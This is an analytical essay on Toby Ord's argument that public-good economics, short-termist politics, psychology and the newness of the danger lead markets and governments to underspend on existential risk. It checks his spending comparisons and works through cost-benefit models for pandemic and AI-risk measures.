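# Toby Ord on why markets and governments neglect existential risk

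## What Ord claims and the ideas it rests on

Toby Ord is an Australian moral philosopher who was working at Oxford University when he published *The Precipice* (2020), a book about the dangers that could end humanity's future and why we should prevent them. He came to the subject after working on global poverty. He had advised the World Health Organization and the World Bank on the ethics of global health, and he founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity. He studied under the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom he calls his mentor, according to The New York Review of Books. The book relies heavily on one of Parfit's arguments.

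Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at about one in six this century, compared with about one in a hundred for the twentieth century. The largest risk this century, at one in ten, is from unaligned artificial intelligence, meaning AI systems whose goals diverge from human interests. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord splits that figure into two estimates. He sees about a 50 per cent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity within a hundred years and, if they do, a 20 per cent chance that humanity loses control of its future, which gives 10 per cent overall.

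Such numbers are not based on a record of past cases, since humanity has never suffered an existential catastrophe. Ord offers them as best guesses, open to revision. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch that anyone studying the subject has to make do with "evidential probabilities", which rest on the best available evidence and some inductive reasoning, and he conceded that this way of thinking risks overreaction.

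Ord ends the second chapter of the book by asking why the world does so little about existential risk if the danger is anywhere near as large as he claims.

### Existential risk and public goods

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk of such a catastrophe. Extinction is the clearest example. A worldwide collapse of civilisation would also count if the survivors could never rebuild, and so would a permanent dystopia, such as a global totalitarian state that nobody could overthrow.

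These outcomes differ from other disasters because they are permanent. In an essay for the United Nations' *Human Development Report 2020*, Ord notes that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, or about a tenth of the world's population. Europe recovered, so the plague does not meet the definition. The definition also excludes threats to the survival of a single country. Societies have learned to manage most other dangers through trial and error, but they cannot learn from an existential catastrophe because nobody recovers from one.

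Ord took the concept of existential risk from Nick Bostrom, a colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who introduced it in 2002. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) defines an existential risk as one that could cause intelligent life from Earth to die out prematurely or permanently lose most of its potential for "desirable future development". Bostrom admits that the word "desirable" involves a value judgement. People who disagree about what makes a future good may disagree about which stable regimes count as catastrophes, though they have much less room to disagree about extinction.

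Ord's argument also rests on the economic concept of a public good, which he explains with clean air. When the air over a region improves, everyone who breathes it benefits, including those who paid nothing, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. These two features define a public good. Markets supply such goods poorly because a firm that cleaned the air couldn't charge most of the people who benefited. Those people could free-ride, meaning they could enjoy the good and leave others to pay. The usual remedy is for a local or national government to fund the good on everyone's behalf.

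Protection from existential risk has both features. A country that prevents a species-ending pandemic protects everybody, and protecting foreigners doesn't make its own citizens any less safe. Unlike clean air, this protection benefits people in every country and people who do not yet exist. Ord calls it an intergenerational global public good. The usual remedy is missing because no government represents all the beneficiaries.

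### Little spending and too little spending

Ord claims that the world spends little on preventing existential catastrophe, and that this is far too little given what is at stake. In his best-known comparison, the world spends more on ice cream. Budget figures are relevant to the first claim, but they cannot establish the second, which needs a different kind of evidence.

Low spending on a risk amounts to neglect only when it falls far below what the stakes justify. To show that it does, Ord needs a view of how likely the catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and whether effort would make it less likely. For large asteroids, a small budget may well be right. In his essay for the United Nations, Ord puts the chance that an asteroid ten kilometres or more across will strike in the next century at below 1 in 150 million, because astronomers have tracked the known ones and found none on course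 to hit.

Ord follows Parfit on how bad human extinction would be. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the second destroys the whole human future. Bostrom calculates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it has room for at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth at least a hundred million lives in expectation.

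Many philosophers would not count future lives this way. On a strict "person-affecting" view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never come into existence lose nothing. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and economist, sets out this dispute in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture that draws on Ord. Ord has two replies. The first is that a catastrophe this century would kill nearly everyone now alive, which would make it the worst event in history by deaths alone. The second is that he thinks other moral traditions lead to the same priority, for instance through a duty to past generations not to abandon what they handed down. The first reply is stronger but supports a smaller claim, because seven billion deaths justify a great deal of spending, though not the near-unlimited sums that 10¹⁶ lives might seem to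 justify.

Ord also argues from uncertainty. If humanity invests in its safety and the duty to do so turns out to be weak, it has wasted some money that could have gone to other good causes. If it fails to invest and the duty was real, it loses everything and cannot correct the mistake. Taken alone, this reasoning would justify spending on any imaginable catastrophe, and Bostrom acknowledges unresolved problems about how to weigh extremely small chances of enormous losses. Ord's estimate of one in six is high enough to avoid those problems. Even if a critic cut it to one in a hundred, the probability would be of a size that people commonly insure against.

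Ord says least about whether effort would help. He writes that human action can address the greatest risks because human action causes them. This shows that prevention is possible, but not how much safety the next million dollars would buy. A sceptic could accept his one-in-six estimate of the risk and still doubt that anyone knows how to spend the money well. Ord does not name a correct sum, but proposes that the world start by spending more on its own survival than on ice cream, and decide from there.

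### Four explanations

Why, then, would the world underspend on something so valuable? Ord gives four kinds of answer.

Ord's economic explanation is that protection from existential risk is a public good. Each country receives only a small share of the benefit of its own efforts and is tempted to free-ride on the efforts of others, while future people cannot pay for protection. His political explanation is that elections and the news cycle push officials to focus on the short term, and that no international body is responsible for protecting humanity as a whole. He also names two psychological causes, the availability heuristic (judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind) and scope insensitivity (failing to care proportionately more about larger harms). His historical explanation is that humanity has been able to destroy itself only since 1945, so moral traditions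 have not had time to take this into account.

Ord does not rank the four explanations, but one of his examples suggests which matter most. If astronomers found a giant asteroid with a greater than 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity later this century, he says, hardly anyone would debate whether to build a deflection system, and it would become the world's first priority. He concludes that indifference to existential risk owes more to disbelief in the danger than to doubts about how much humanity's survival matters. If so, psychology and history explain most of the neglect, because they account for the disbelief, whereas free-riding and short terms of office would hold back even governments that accepted the danger.

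Asteroid defence is a relatively easy case, however. Bostrom points out that any state with a space industry could build one by itself, but giving up a dangerous line of research may require every state to join, because a single state that continued could undo the benefit. States that managed to defend against asteroids might therefore still fail to restrain an arms race, even if they all feared it.

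### A danger that dates from 1945

The historical explanation is the most hopeful of the four, because time alone might weaken it. Ord tells the history in the book and again in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure...* (2020), a talk published by the website Edge. He finds little serious thought about human extinction before about 1900, when H. G. Wells lectured on the ways humanity might fail. The atomic bomb made this remote possibility pressing. Three days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell began an essay on what it meant for humanity's future, and scientists who had built the weapon soon founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to lead a public discussion of how to avoid global destruction. Russell and Albert Einstein led the thinking for some twenty years and proposed world government as the answer.

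A second wave came in the early 1980s. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell argued that losing everyone is far worse than losing almost everyone, because it destroys the future along with the present. Ord knows of nobody who drew this distinction earlier. In 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues described nuclear winter. Soot from burning cities would rise above the clouds, where rain cannot wash it out, and block sunlight for years, causing crops to fail worldwide. Parfit published his comparison of the two wars a year later.

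The alarm spread far beyond scholars. In 1982 a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to protest against nuclear weapons, by Ord's account the largest protest in American history. The movement reached Australia, which had no nuclear weapons, and Ord's parents took him to marches as a small child. In his essay for the United Nations, Ord recalls that both Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev said the possibility of nuclear winter weighed heavily on their minds. He credits such concern with part of the deep cut in nuclear arsenals since the late 1980s.

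Ord thinks the concern then faded because people had attached it to nuclear weapons alone. Philosophers wrote about "nuclear ethics" and had no general category for threats to humanity's future, so people lost interest in the whole subject when the Cold War ended and nuclear war seemed less likely. The general category came later, when the philosopher John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) surveyed many possible causes of extinction and Bostrom extended the idea in 2002 to permanent collapse and dystopia. The chronology is sound. The scholars SJ Beard and Torres trace thoughts of human extinction by natural causes back to the later nineteenth century, and they too find that a research field emerged only in the last two decades.

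It is less clear that newness explains the neglect. Within forty years of the first bomb, large numbers of people and the leaders of both superpowers took the end of humanity seriously. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, attention should have kept growing in the 1990s, but it shrank. Some of that decline was reasonable, since the danger had shrunk too. The marchers of 1982 also feared for themselves and their children, under missiles that already existed, so their protests are weaker evidence that people will march over a pathogen nobody has yet made or on behalf of generations centuries away.

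Bostrom extends the newness explanation by suggesting that, until recently, there may have been little need to think about existential risk and few opportunities to reduce it. Most of the really large risks still seemed to him to lie years ahead. If so, some of the past inattention was not a failure, and the charge of neglect applies mainly to the present.

Environmentalism gives Ord hope that protecting humanity's future will also become part of common morality, and he wrote the book partly to bring that about. The movement reached international politics only about twenty years before he was born, yet he grew up being taught that care for the environment was a central part of morality, and his generation found it hard to believe that anyone had ever ignored it. In the Edge talk, he remarks that people now treat recycling as a test of good character.

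The environmental movement is an encouraging precedent for changing attitudes, but less so for getting results. The environment became a moral cause half a century ago, yet Ord told Fitch that governments are still doing far less about climate change than people of the future would want. Environmentalists could also point to visible damage, whereas campaigners against existential risk must build political will, in Ord's words, "without salient examples from our parents' generation ringing in our ears".

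### The same argument in shorter and earlier forms

In his essay for the United Nations, published the same year as the book, Ord also lists four reasons for neglect, but not the same four as in the book. The first is that protection from existential risk is an intergenerational global public good, which creates a temptation to free-ride. The second is that international cooperation is slow. If every new risk needs its own treaty, and each treaty arrives decades after the risk becomes prominent, humanity may "forever be playing catchup". The third is a lack of clear responsibility, since national leaders regard the protection of humanity as "above the pay grade", yet nations have never formally given the task to an international institution. The fourth reason is newness.

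Ord's brief essay for readers concerned with development policy drops the availability heuristic, scope insensitivity and short electoral horizons. He gives no reason for leaving them out, though he may not have had room. Much of his case still holds without any claim about faulty reasoning. Even citizens who reasoned well and had patient leaders would face free-riding, slow treaties and a task that is nobody's responsibility. Solving those problems requires new institutions, whereas a public that cannot picture the danger must first be persuaded.

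Most of the economic explanation predates Ord. Bostrom had already called reducing existential risk a global public good, which markets tend to undersupply because even a large nation captures only a small portion of the value. He added that the benefits extend to all future generations, so even a world state might capture only a small fraction of them. In the same paper, he also named free-riding, scope insensitivity and the newness of the ideas. The Future of Humanity Institute repeated the public-good argument in one sentence of a 2017 report, three years before Ord's book.

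Bostrom's list of obstacles usefully extends Ord's by covering research as well as spending, and it includes two problems that a larger budget would not by itself remove. He argues that the biggest risks do not fit the methods of any established discipline, so new money might flow to minor risks that researchers in existing fields already know how to study. He also worries that governments could use speculative dangers to justify aggression or oppressive security agencies, and so make the world less safe.

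## What the spending comparisons show

Ord uses three comparisons to support his claim that the world spends little on preventing existential catastrophe. They concern spending on the Biological Weapons Convention (the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons), on AI safety, and on all efforts to keep humanity's own technologies from destroying it.

| Protection | Annual spending | Compared with | Annual amount |
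|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (2019) | $1.4 million | Running an average McDonald's restaurant (2018) | $2.8 million |
| Reducing existential risk from AI (about 2020) | Tens of millions of dollars | Making AI more capable (about 2020) | Billions of dollars |
| All targeted protection from human technologies (about 2020) | Under $0.9 billion | The ice cream market (2018) | $60 billion |

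The treaty's figure comes from the budget papers of its support unit, and the ice cream figure from the market research firm IMARC Group. Ord gives only orders of magnitude for AI, and he gives no total for protection because he thinks an exact sum is hard to work out. The $0.9 billion in the table is an upper limit that follows from a statement later in the book.

### Checking the figures

Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* (2020) quotes Ord as saying that the Convention's budget is "less than the average McDonald's restaurant". Ord means what a restaurant costs to run, not what it earns. In 2018 McDonald's spent $8.27 billion running the restaurants it operated itself. It had 3,133 of them at the start of the year and 2,770 at the end, and dividing the cost by the average of the two counts gives $2.8 million each. Their sales averaged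 about $3.4 million each.

However, franchisees rather than the company ran about 93 per cent of McDonald's restaurants. Their restaurants sold about $2.5 million worth of food each, so a typical McDonald's probably costs somewhat less than $2.8 million to run. Ord's comparison would fail only if it cost no more than half that.

The ice cream comparison depends on Ord's later statement that targeted work on existential risk receives less than 0.001 per cent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. With gross world product at roughly $88 trillion, that is less than $880 million, or about one seventieth of the ice cream market. The treaty and AI safety together account for at most slightly more than a tenth of this sum, so Ord's estimate leaves a large margin for other work.

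Ord proposes raising the spending at least a hundredfold. If it is now near his upper estimate, that would bring it to about $88 billion, more than the world spends on ice cream. He treats this as a starting point and suggests 1 per cent of gross world product, about $880 billion, as a possible longer-term target. He seems to have gone further at a Nuclear Threat Initiative seminar. *Philosopher Toby Ord on Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, Lacey's account of the seminar, reports that he wanted the commitment to begin at 1 per cent.

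The comparison with ice cream spending is accurate, but almost any specialised public programme looks tiny beside a worldwide consumer market. The gap shows that humanity spends little on protection relative to what it can afford. We can't infer from it that people prefer ice cream, because protection is a public good that individuals can't buy for themselves.

### What counts as protection

The treaty's budget is a poor measure of what the world spends on biosecurity. National governments pay for disease surveillance, laboratory safety and vaccines, and a United Nations plan for 2026 includes work by its disarmament office on emerging biosecurity risks. A small budget also doesn't prove that a treaty achieves little. CBW Events (2026), a service that reports on the Convention's meetings, gives the treaty much of the credit for the fact that biological weapons have not become widespread over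 the past half-century, as many commentators had feared they would. It also notes that people often call the treaty weak because it has no institutional structure and no formal means of verification.

That success is only partly reassuring, because Ord is concerned with the future. He estimates about a one in thirty chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Cheaper and more powerful biotechnology could let small groups make such pathogens, and a treaty between states does not directly restrain those groups.

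The total for all protection depends even more on what one includes. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, estimates that doubling the world's spending on clean energy research until 2050 would cost $662 billion, which implies that the world already spends roughly $25 billion a year on it. If that counted as protection from existential risk, Ord's total would be nearly thirty times larger, though still below the ice cream market. Adding pandemic preparedness, arms control and the cost of cutting emissions could easily push the total past $60 billion.

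Ord counts only spending aimed at existential risk, so his total understates how much spending helps protect against it. A vaccine factory built for ordinary epidemics, for example, would also help in an extreme one. But including all climate and health spending would make the total too high, because most of that spending addresses harms that are already happening or are likely soon, and it may do little in the rare case that would end civilisation. His figure is best read as an estimate of how much the world spends specifically on the worst cases.

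### The missing research

Ord makes a similar complaint about science. Between 1991 and the time he wrote the book, scientists published only two climate simulations of a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, although both countries kept hundreds of missiles ready to launch within minutes throughout that period. Researchers had also paid little attention to warming of more than 6°C, and it was left out of official reports and policy debates. Ord told Times Higher Education that a huge amount of work goes into climate change but "only a fraction of it looks at the worst outcomes".

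Ord attributes some of this neglect to academic careers. Journals more readily accept an article on a question that thousands have already written about, with clear technical problems to solve, than one on a subject that seems too big for the profession. Ord could ignore this pressure because the European Research Council and a philanthropist paid for years of uninterrupted work. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Andrew Leigh describes a related gap among economists. Their standard tools suit small changes and risks that markets can price, and economists are less comfortable with enormous events whose probability is itself uncertain.

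The research gaps are better evidence of neglect than spending on ice cream is. A few more simulations would cost little compared with the rest of climate science, and governments that plan for nuclear war have an obvious use for the results. It is therefore hard to argue that people had weighed the cost of the simulations and decided against running them.

Researchers have since filled part of the gap. In a 2022 *Nature Food* paper, Lili Xia and colleagues combined simulations of nuclear winter with models of crops and fisheries, and estimated that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia. In *Climate Endgame*, published the same year, Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed a research programme on catastrophic warming. They still considered the worst cases dangerously underexplored.

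### When a small budget is too small

Whether these sums amount to neglect depends first on the size of the risk, and the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions Ord's estimate of it. A reader sceptical enough about estimates for unprecedented events could put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 1,000, more than 160 times lower than Ord's one in six.

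Even an estimate this low would not make the present budget obviously adequate. A 1 in 1,000 chance that all eight billion people now alive will die amounts to eight million expected deaths over the century, or about 80,000 a year. Ord's ceiling of $880 million comes to $11,000 per expected death, not counting future generations. To defend the budget, a sceptic therefore has to argue either that the risk is even lower or that more money would not help.

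The reviewer also raises a problem that remains even if the total risk is as high as Ord's estimate of one in six. A project can only slightly reduce one part of that risk, and the reduction may be minute. Suppose a sum of money could either save 100 people for certain or raise the chance of preserving humanity's future by one in a billion. Anyone who maximises expected value must choose the second option if the future is valuable enough, and the reviewer shows that many other theories lead to the same choice. Plenty of people would still hesitate to make it.

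In *Defending the far future*, a review of the book, the philosopher Robert Sparrow gives a reason to expect that money will sometimes achieve little. Ord argues that bans cannot stop dangerous technologies, since a few rogue actors could ignore them. Sparrow replies that the same actors could ignore regulation whenever it got in the way of profit or national interest, which is when regulation matters most. If he is right, a regulator with ten times the budget might achieve little more without the political power to enforce its rules.

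Sparrow is more worried that concern about extinction will distract people from smaller but more pressing disasters. Ord thinks even 20°C of warming would probably not cause human extinction, though it would be an unparalleled tragedy. Sparrow is not very reassured by this, given the damage 1°C has already done.

Alexandrie and Eden's *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?* models policymakers who divide a fixed budget among the risks of these disasters, care only about people now alive, and get diminishing returns from spending on each risk. They do best when the last dollar spent on each risk saves the same expected number of present lives. In symbols, *r* × *u* = λ for every risk, where *r* is how much the last dollar lowers the disaster's probability, *u* is the share of people now alive whom the disaster would kill, and λ is the same for all risks.

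Someone who also values future lives would replace *u* with *w*, the share of all present and future lives that the disaster would destroy. The last dollar is then worth λ × *w*/*u*. For extinction both shares are 1, so the dollar is still worth λ. For a disaster that kills a quarter of humanity, the value depends on whether the population recovers. If it stays a quarter smaller for ever, both shares are 0.25 and the last dollar is worth λ, as it is for extinction. If it recovers, so that the disaster destroys only a hundredth of all present and future lives, the last dollar is worth a twenty-fifth of λ.

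The model gives Sparrow some support, because lesser disasters can deserve equal priority at the margin even for someone who cares about the distant future. But this result depends on governments having already divided their money well between the risks. Ord thinks they neglect the largest risks even if we count only present lives. If he is right, the next dollar spent on preventing extinction would do more good than the model implies.

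Sparrow's objection is also stronger when applied to political attention than to money. The roughly $88 billion that Ord suggests as a starting point is only 0.1 per cent of world output, so governments could pay for it without cutting climate programmes. They have less room on the political agenda for another urgent cause. Sparrow accepts much of the charge that governments neglect such risks, since experts predicted global heating and a pandemic decades ago and governments failed to do what was needed.

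### The figures in 2025 and 2026

The treaty's support unit is still very small. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five members of the unit and an intern as the secretariat for a meeting of 119 delegations. This suggests a budget of the same order of magnitude as in 2019.

Increasing the treaty's budget requires agreement among its members, who handle budgetary matters at their annual meetings, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. At the December 2025 meeting, members could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. Delegates had planned to meet for three days, but according to the draft report they adopted their conclusions on the first day.

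A separate working group has been negotiating ways to strengthen the treaty. In February 2026, CBW Events reported, its members agreed on a paragraph that would expand the support unit's role but left the number of new staff blank. The unit circulated a seventh revision of the text in late August, after the group's second-to-last session, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The final session begins on 7 December 2026. For now the obstacle is political agreement, since even doubling the $1.4 million budget would cost the members almost nothing.

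Spending on AI safety has grown since Ord's book. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, cites the software engineer Stephen McAleese, who analysed grant databases and estimated annual spending on existential risk from AI at a little over $100 million. Lee's *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter calling for more government funding, puts AI safety spending worldwide at $100 million to $200 million. Longview Philanthropy puts the price of a tenfold increase at $1.5 billion, which implies a current level of about $150 million. These estimates may share some data, but they all indicate that the total has grown from tens of millions of dollars to more than a hundred million.

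Governments contribute little of this. Lee puts the budget of the US government's AI Safety Institute at $10 million, compared with a military budget of $820 billion in 2024, and adds that the institute did not focus on the danger of AI taking control. The worldwide total is only about 0.03 per cent of the sum that could be justified according to the economist Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

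Spending on AI itself has grown much faster. The largest American technology companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in data centres and chips, mostly for AI. If $50 million went to safety and $5 billion to capabilities when Ord was writing, which fits his orders of magnitude, the ratio was 1 to 100. With $150 million for safety and $300 billion for AI, it would now be 1 to 2,000. Much of that investment goes to serving customers rather than making AI more capable, but counting only a tenth of it would still give a ratio of 1 to 200.

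Safety work inside AI companies could change this comparison, since grant databases miss most of it and companies rarely publish what it costs. Companies would have to spend nearly $3 billion a year on safety to restore a ratio of 1 to 100 against $300 billion of capability spending. Unless they are spending that much, safety funding has fallen relative to capability spending since 2020, even though it is several times larger than it was.

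## Why economic theory predicts too little protection

Economists expect people to spend too little on a good when most of its benefits go to others. Ord applies this reasoning to protection against existential risk by markets, countries and generations. In each case, whoever would have to pay for the protection would get only part of the benefit.

Markets undersupply protection just as they undersupply clean air, and a national government cannot fully make up the difference, because most of the people who benefit live in other countries. Ord uses population to estimate each country's share of the benefit. Britain has about 70 million people, less than 1 per cent of the world's total. Even a well-informed British government that cared about its citizens' long-term interests would therefore value protection at only about 1/100 of its worth to the world, but it would bear the whole cost if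 it acted alone. The fraction is about 1/50 for Russia, 1/20 for the United States and 1/5 for China.

If all countries acted together, they would overcome the national problem. Ord thinks they would still do too little, because people alive today are only a small part of all the present and future people who stand to benefit.

The same incentives encourage countries to create danger. Only about 1 per cent of the harm from a reckless British policy would fall on British people, so a government that considered only them would take far too many risks with humanity's future. Ord expects this problem to grow if small groups or individuals become able to cause an existential catastrophe.

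### A worked example

Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. With 8.2 billion people alive, it would save 82,000 lives in expectation.

Governments compare lives with dollars using the value of a statistical life, estimated from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If people will pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the value is $10 million, which is close to the figure American agencies use.

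| Who counts | Expected lives saved | Value at $10 million a life | Gain per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive | 82,000 | $820 billion | $82 |
| Americans only | 3,400 | $34 billion | $3.40 |
| Britons only | 690 | $6.9 billion | $0.69 |

The programme's benefits to the world would far exceed its cost, but Britain would spend more than it gained if it acted alone. Any group of countries with a combined population of 100 million would recover the cost, so Britain and France could fund the programme together and both gain more than they spent.

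The United States should pay for it even if no other country helps. But it would refuse to pay more than $34 billion for the same reduction in risk, although the world as a whole would gain from any price up to $820 billion. (That upper figure is generous, because poorer countries place a lower money value on reducing risk.)

The gap is much wider when future generations are counted. In his essay for the United Nations, Ord says humanity could last at least as long as it has already existed. If it lasts another 200,000 years with about 100 million births a year, 20 trillion people are yet to be born. The programme would then preserve 200 million future lives in expectation, about 2,400 times the number it saves among people now alive. An American government that counted only living Americans would count about one sixty-thousandth of the lives at stake.

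This last step depends on an ethical judgement, so someone with a person-affecting view can accept Ord's point about countries but reject his point about generations.

The step also depends on how economists value future benefits, which they commonly discount by several per cent a year. Ord calculates that at 5 per cent a year, humanity's whole future is worth only about 20 times as much as next year, and everything after 2100 is worth less than next year alone. He accepts discounting for money but thinks it absurd for wellbeing over such long periods, because it would imply that curing one person's headache in a million years matters more than saving a billion people from agony in two million years.

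### Why a small share does not explain near-zero spending

The example also reveals a weakness in Ord's explanation. A share of 1/20 explains why the United States would undervalue protection, but not why it would spend almost nothing, since human extinction would still kill every American. If programmes as good as the hypothetical one in the example exist, even a completely selfish United States should already be paying for them.

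In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates of the risks from AI and engineered pandemics with his 5 per cent chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years. Together these imply a 17 per cent chance of a disaster in that period that kills at least five billion people, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. On these figures, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a disaster in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

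They then propose a package of measures for the American government. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that searches wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

1. A catastrophe that kills five billion of at most nine billion people gives each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying, so the package lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 percentage points.
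2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces the sum to $646 billion.

About $517 billion of this would go to Americans who are already alive. The package therefore passes an ordinary cost-benefit test without counting foreigners or future generations. Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose a low value of life and a high discount rate. With figures they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

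Shulman and Thornley's assumption that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points is harder to check. They defend it mainly as a low threshold, asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. The package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, which is one thirtieth of the danger they assume. But if the danger is ten times smaller, the package has to remove a third of it to break even.

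They have firmer evidence for the pandemic measures, because they can use the record of past pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting their yearly probability from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019. Its small share of the world's population cannot explain why it spent so little, because the $32 billion counts only American losses.

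Charles Jones reaches much larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. His baseline is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone about ten years from now. He assumes that money can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a year's national income would remove half of the removable part. He values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. In the March 2025 version, he concludes that the United States should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. When he varies the assumptions across ten million simulations, the best amount averages 8.1 per cent of GDP. It is at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent.

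These results look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 per cent of income for ten years costs each American about 1.6 years' income, or $88,000 at his figure for yearly consumption. It lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. His formula seems to include ten years of spending in the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption in the cost.

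With all ten years of cost included, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is nothing, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. At a higher risk of 5 per cent, the corrected calculation supports spending about 8 per cent of GDP a year. In a survey that Jones cites, AI researchers gave a median risk estimate of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording, though they were not asked about the next ten years alone.

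In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner find that a government that cared about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to remove the danger from AI completely. This holds even on the very low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But no known programme can remove the danger completely. Shulman and Thornley's argument is more useful for judging governments because it concerns measures that a government could buy.

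### What a defender of Ord can answer

Ord can accept that the United States is failing to protect even its own citizens. The economic explanation is one of four he offers, and his fractions describe how a well-informed government would behave, so a government that does not believe in the danger will spend less than its share would justify.

Ord can also point out that the public-good problem occurs inside each country. A hypothetical programme might cost $29 per American and give each of them $100 worth of safety. Few people would spend weeks campaigning for that benefit, especially when they would receive it anyway if others campaigned. As Shulman and Thornley put it, "working for a safer world is in few people's self-interest".

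This reply helps, but it would apply equally to national defence, on which governments spend heavily. Ord has to turn to politics and psychology to explain why governments treat existential risk differently.

National shares matter more when protection is expensive. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, as much as their package does. On their cautious figures, the measure would cost the United States more than it was worth to Americans, but a coalition of countries would gain by sharing the cost. Ord's theory correctly predicts that no single country would pay for such a measure.

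### What one country can do alone

Some kinds of protection need cooperation however little they cost. Bostrom's contrast between asteroid defence and dangerous research illustrates a general distinction that the economist Scott Barrett draws in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). One country can supply some global public goods for everyone, while other goods require every country to take part. Eradicating smallpox required every country to take part, because the virus could have spread again from anywhere it survived.

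Asteroid tracking is a good test of whether free-riding prevents countries from protecting the world. In 1998 the US Congress asked NASA to find at least 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years, and the United States has paid for most of the search. According to Ord's essay for the United Nations, about 920 of these asteroids are between one and ten kilometres across, and astronomers have found about 95 per cent of them. The chance that one will strike is 1 in 6,000 in an average century but only 1 in 120,000 in the next, because the danger comes from the few that astronomers have not yet found.

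The United States supplied this protection even though other countries received it almost free. In 2022 NASA went further and changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. Free-riding evidently does not stop a rich country from protecting everyone when it can do so cheaply and alone.

Protection from engineered pandemics is partly of this kind. One country could develop a vaccine or a better way of detecting new pathogens that others could then use. Preventing the release of a pathogen is harder because it depends on the least careful laboratory or supplier. Andrew Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture cites researchers who spent about $100,000 and roughly six months making horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they had ordered. Companies that sell DNA can screen their orders for dangerous sequences, but an attacker needs to find only one company that doesn't.

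Similarly, a single AI laboratory might discover how to keep very capable systems under control and publish the method, but every developer able to build a dangerous system would then have to use it, even when it was slow or costly. Shulman and Thornley note that, other things being equal, the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to go ahead.

The lack of an international body, which Ord describes, matters most for these tasks, because a single objecting country can block a common effort. Free-riding is a good explanation for why countries fail to agree on limits, but a poor one for why research is underfunded, since the United States or China could pay for it alone.

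### Why firms and investors add to the danger

Companies have even less reason than countries to consider harm to the rest of the world. In a May 2026 lecture, Leigh builds on Ord's account by comparing what innovators earn from new capabilities and from safeguards. In his model, the risk of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability and falls with the stock of defences. A company that builds a more powerful AI system keeps much of the profit, but the benefits of a new safeguard go largely to its rivals and to future generations. Companies will therefore invest too much in capability and too little in defence, even if nobody wants a catastrophe.

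Ord's argument about shares explains why a country might tolerate a dangerous technology, and Leigh's explains why companies hurry to build it. Leigh proposes changing the mix of innovation so that defences keep pace with capabilities, rather than slowing all growth.

Leigh supports this with theory and examples but does not measure how large the imbalance is. Companies have commercial reasons to make some things safe, since customers will not pay for an AI system that ignores their instructions. The threat of lawsuits adds to those reasons, but a company cannot lose more than it owns, so once the damages exceed that amount, a worse disaster costs it nothing extra. At $10 million a life, ten million deaths would amount to $100 trillion, far more than any company is worth.

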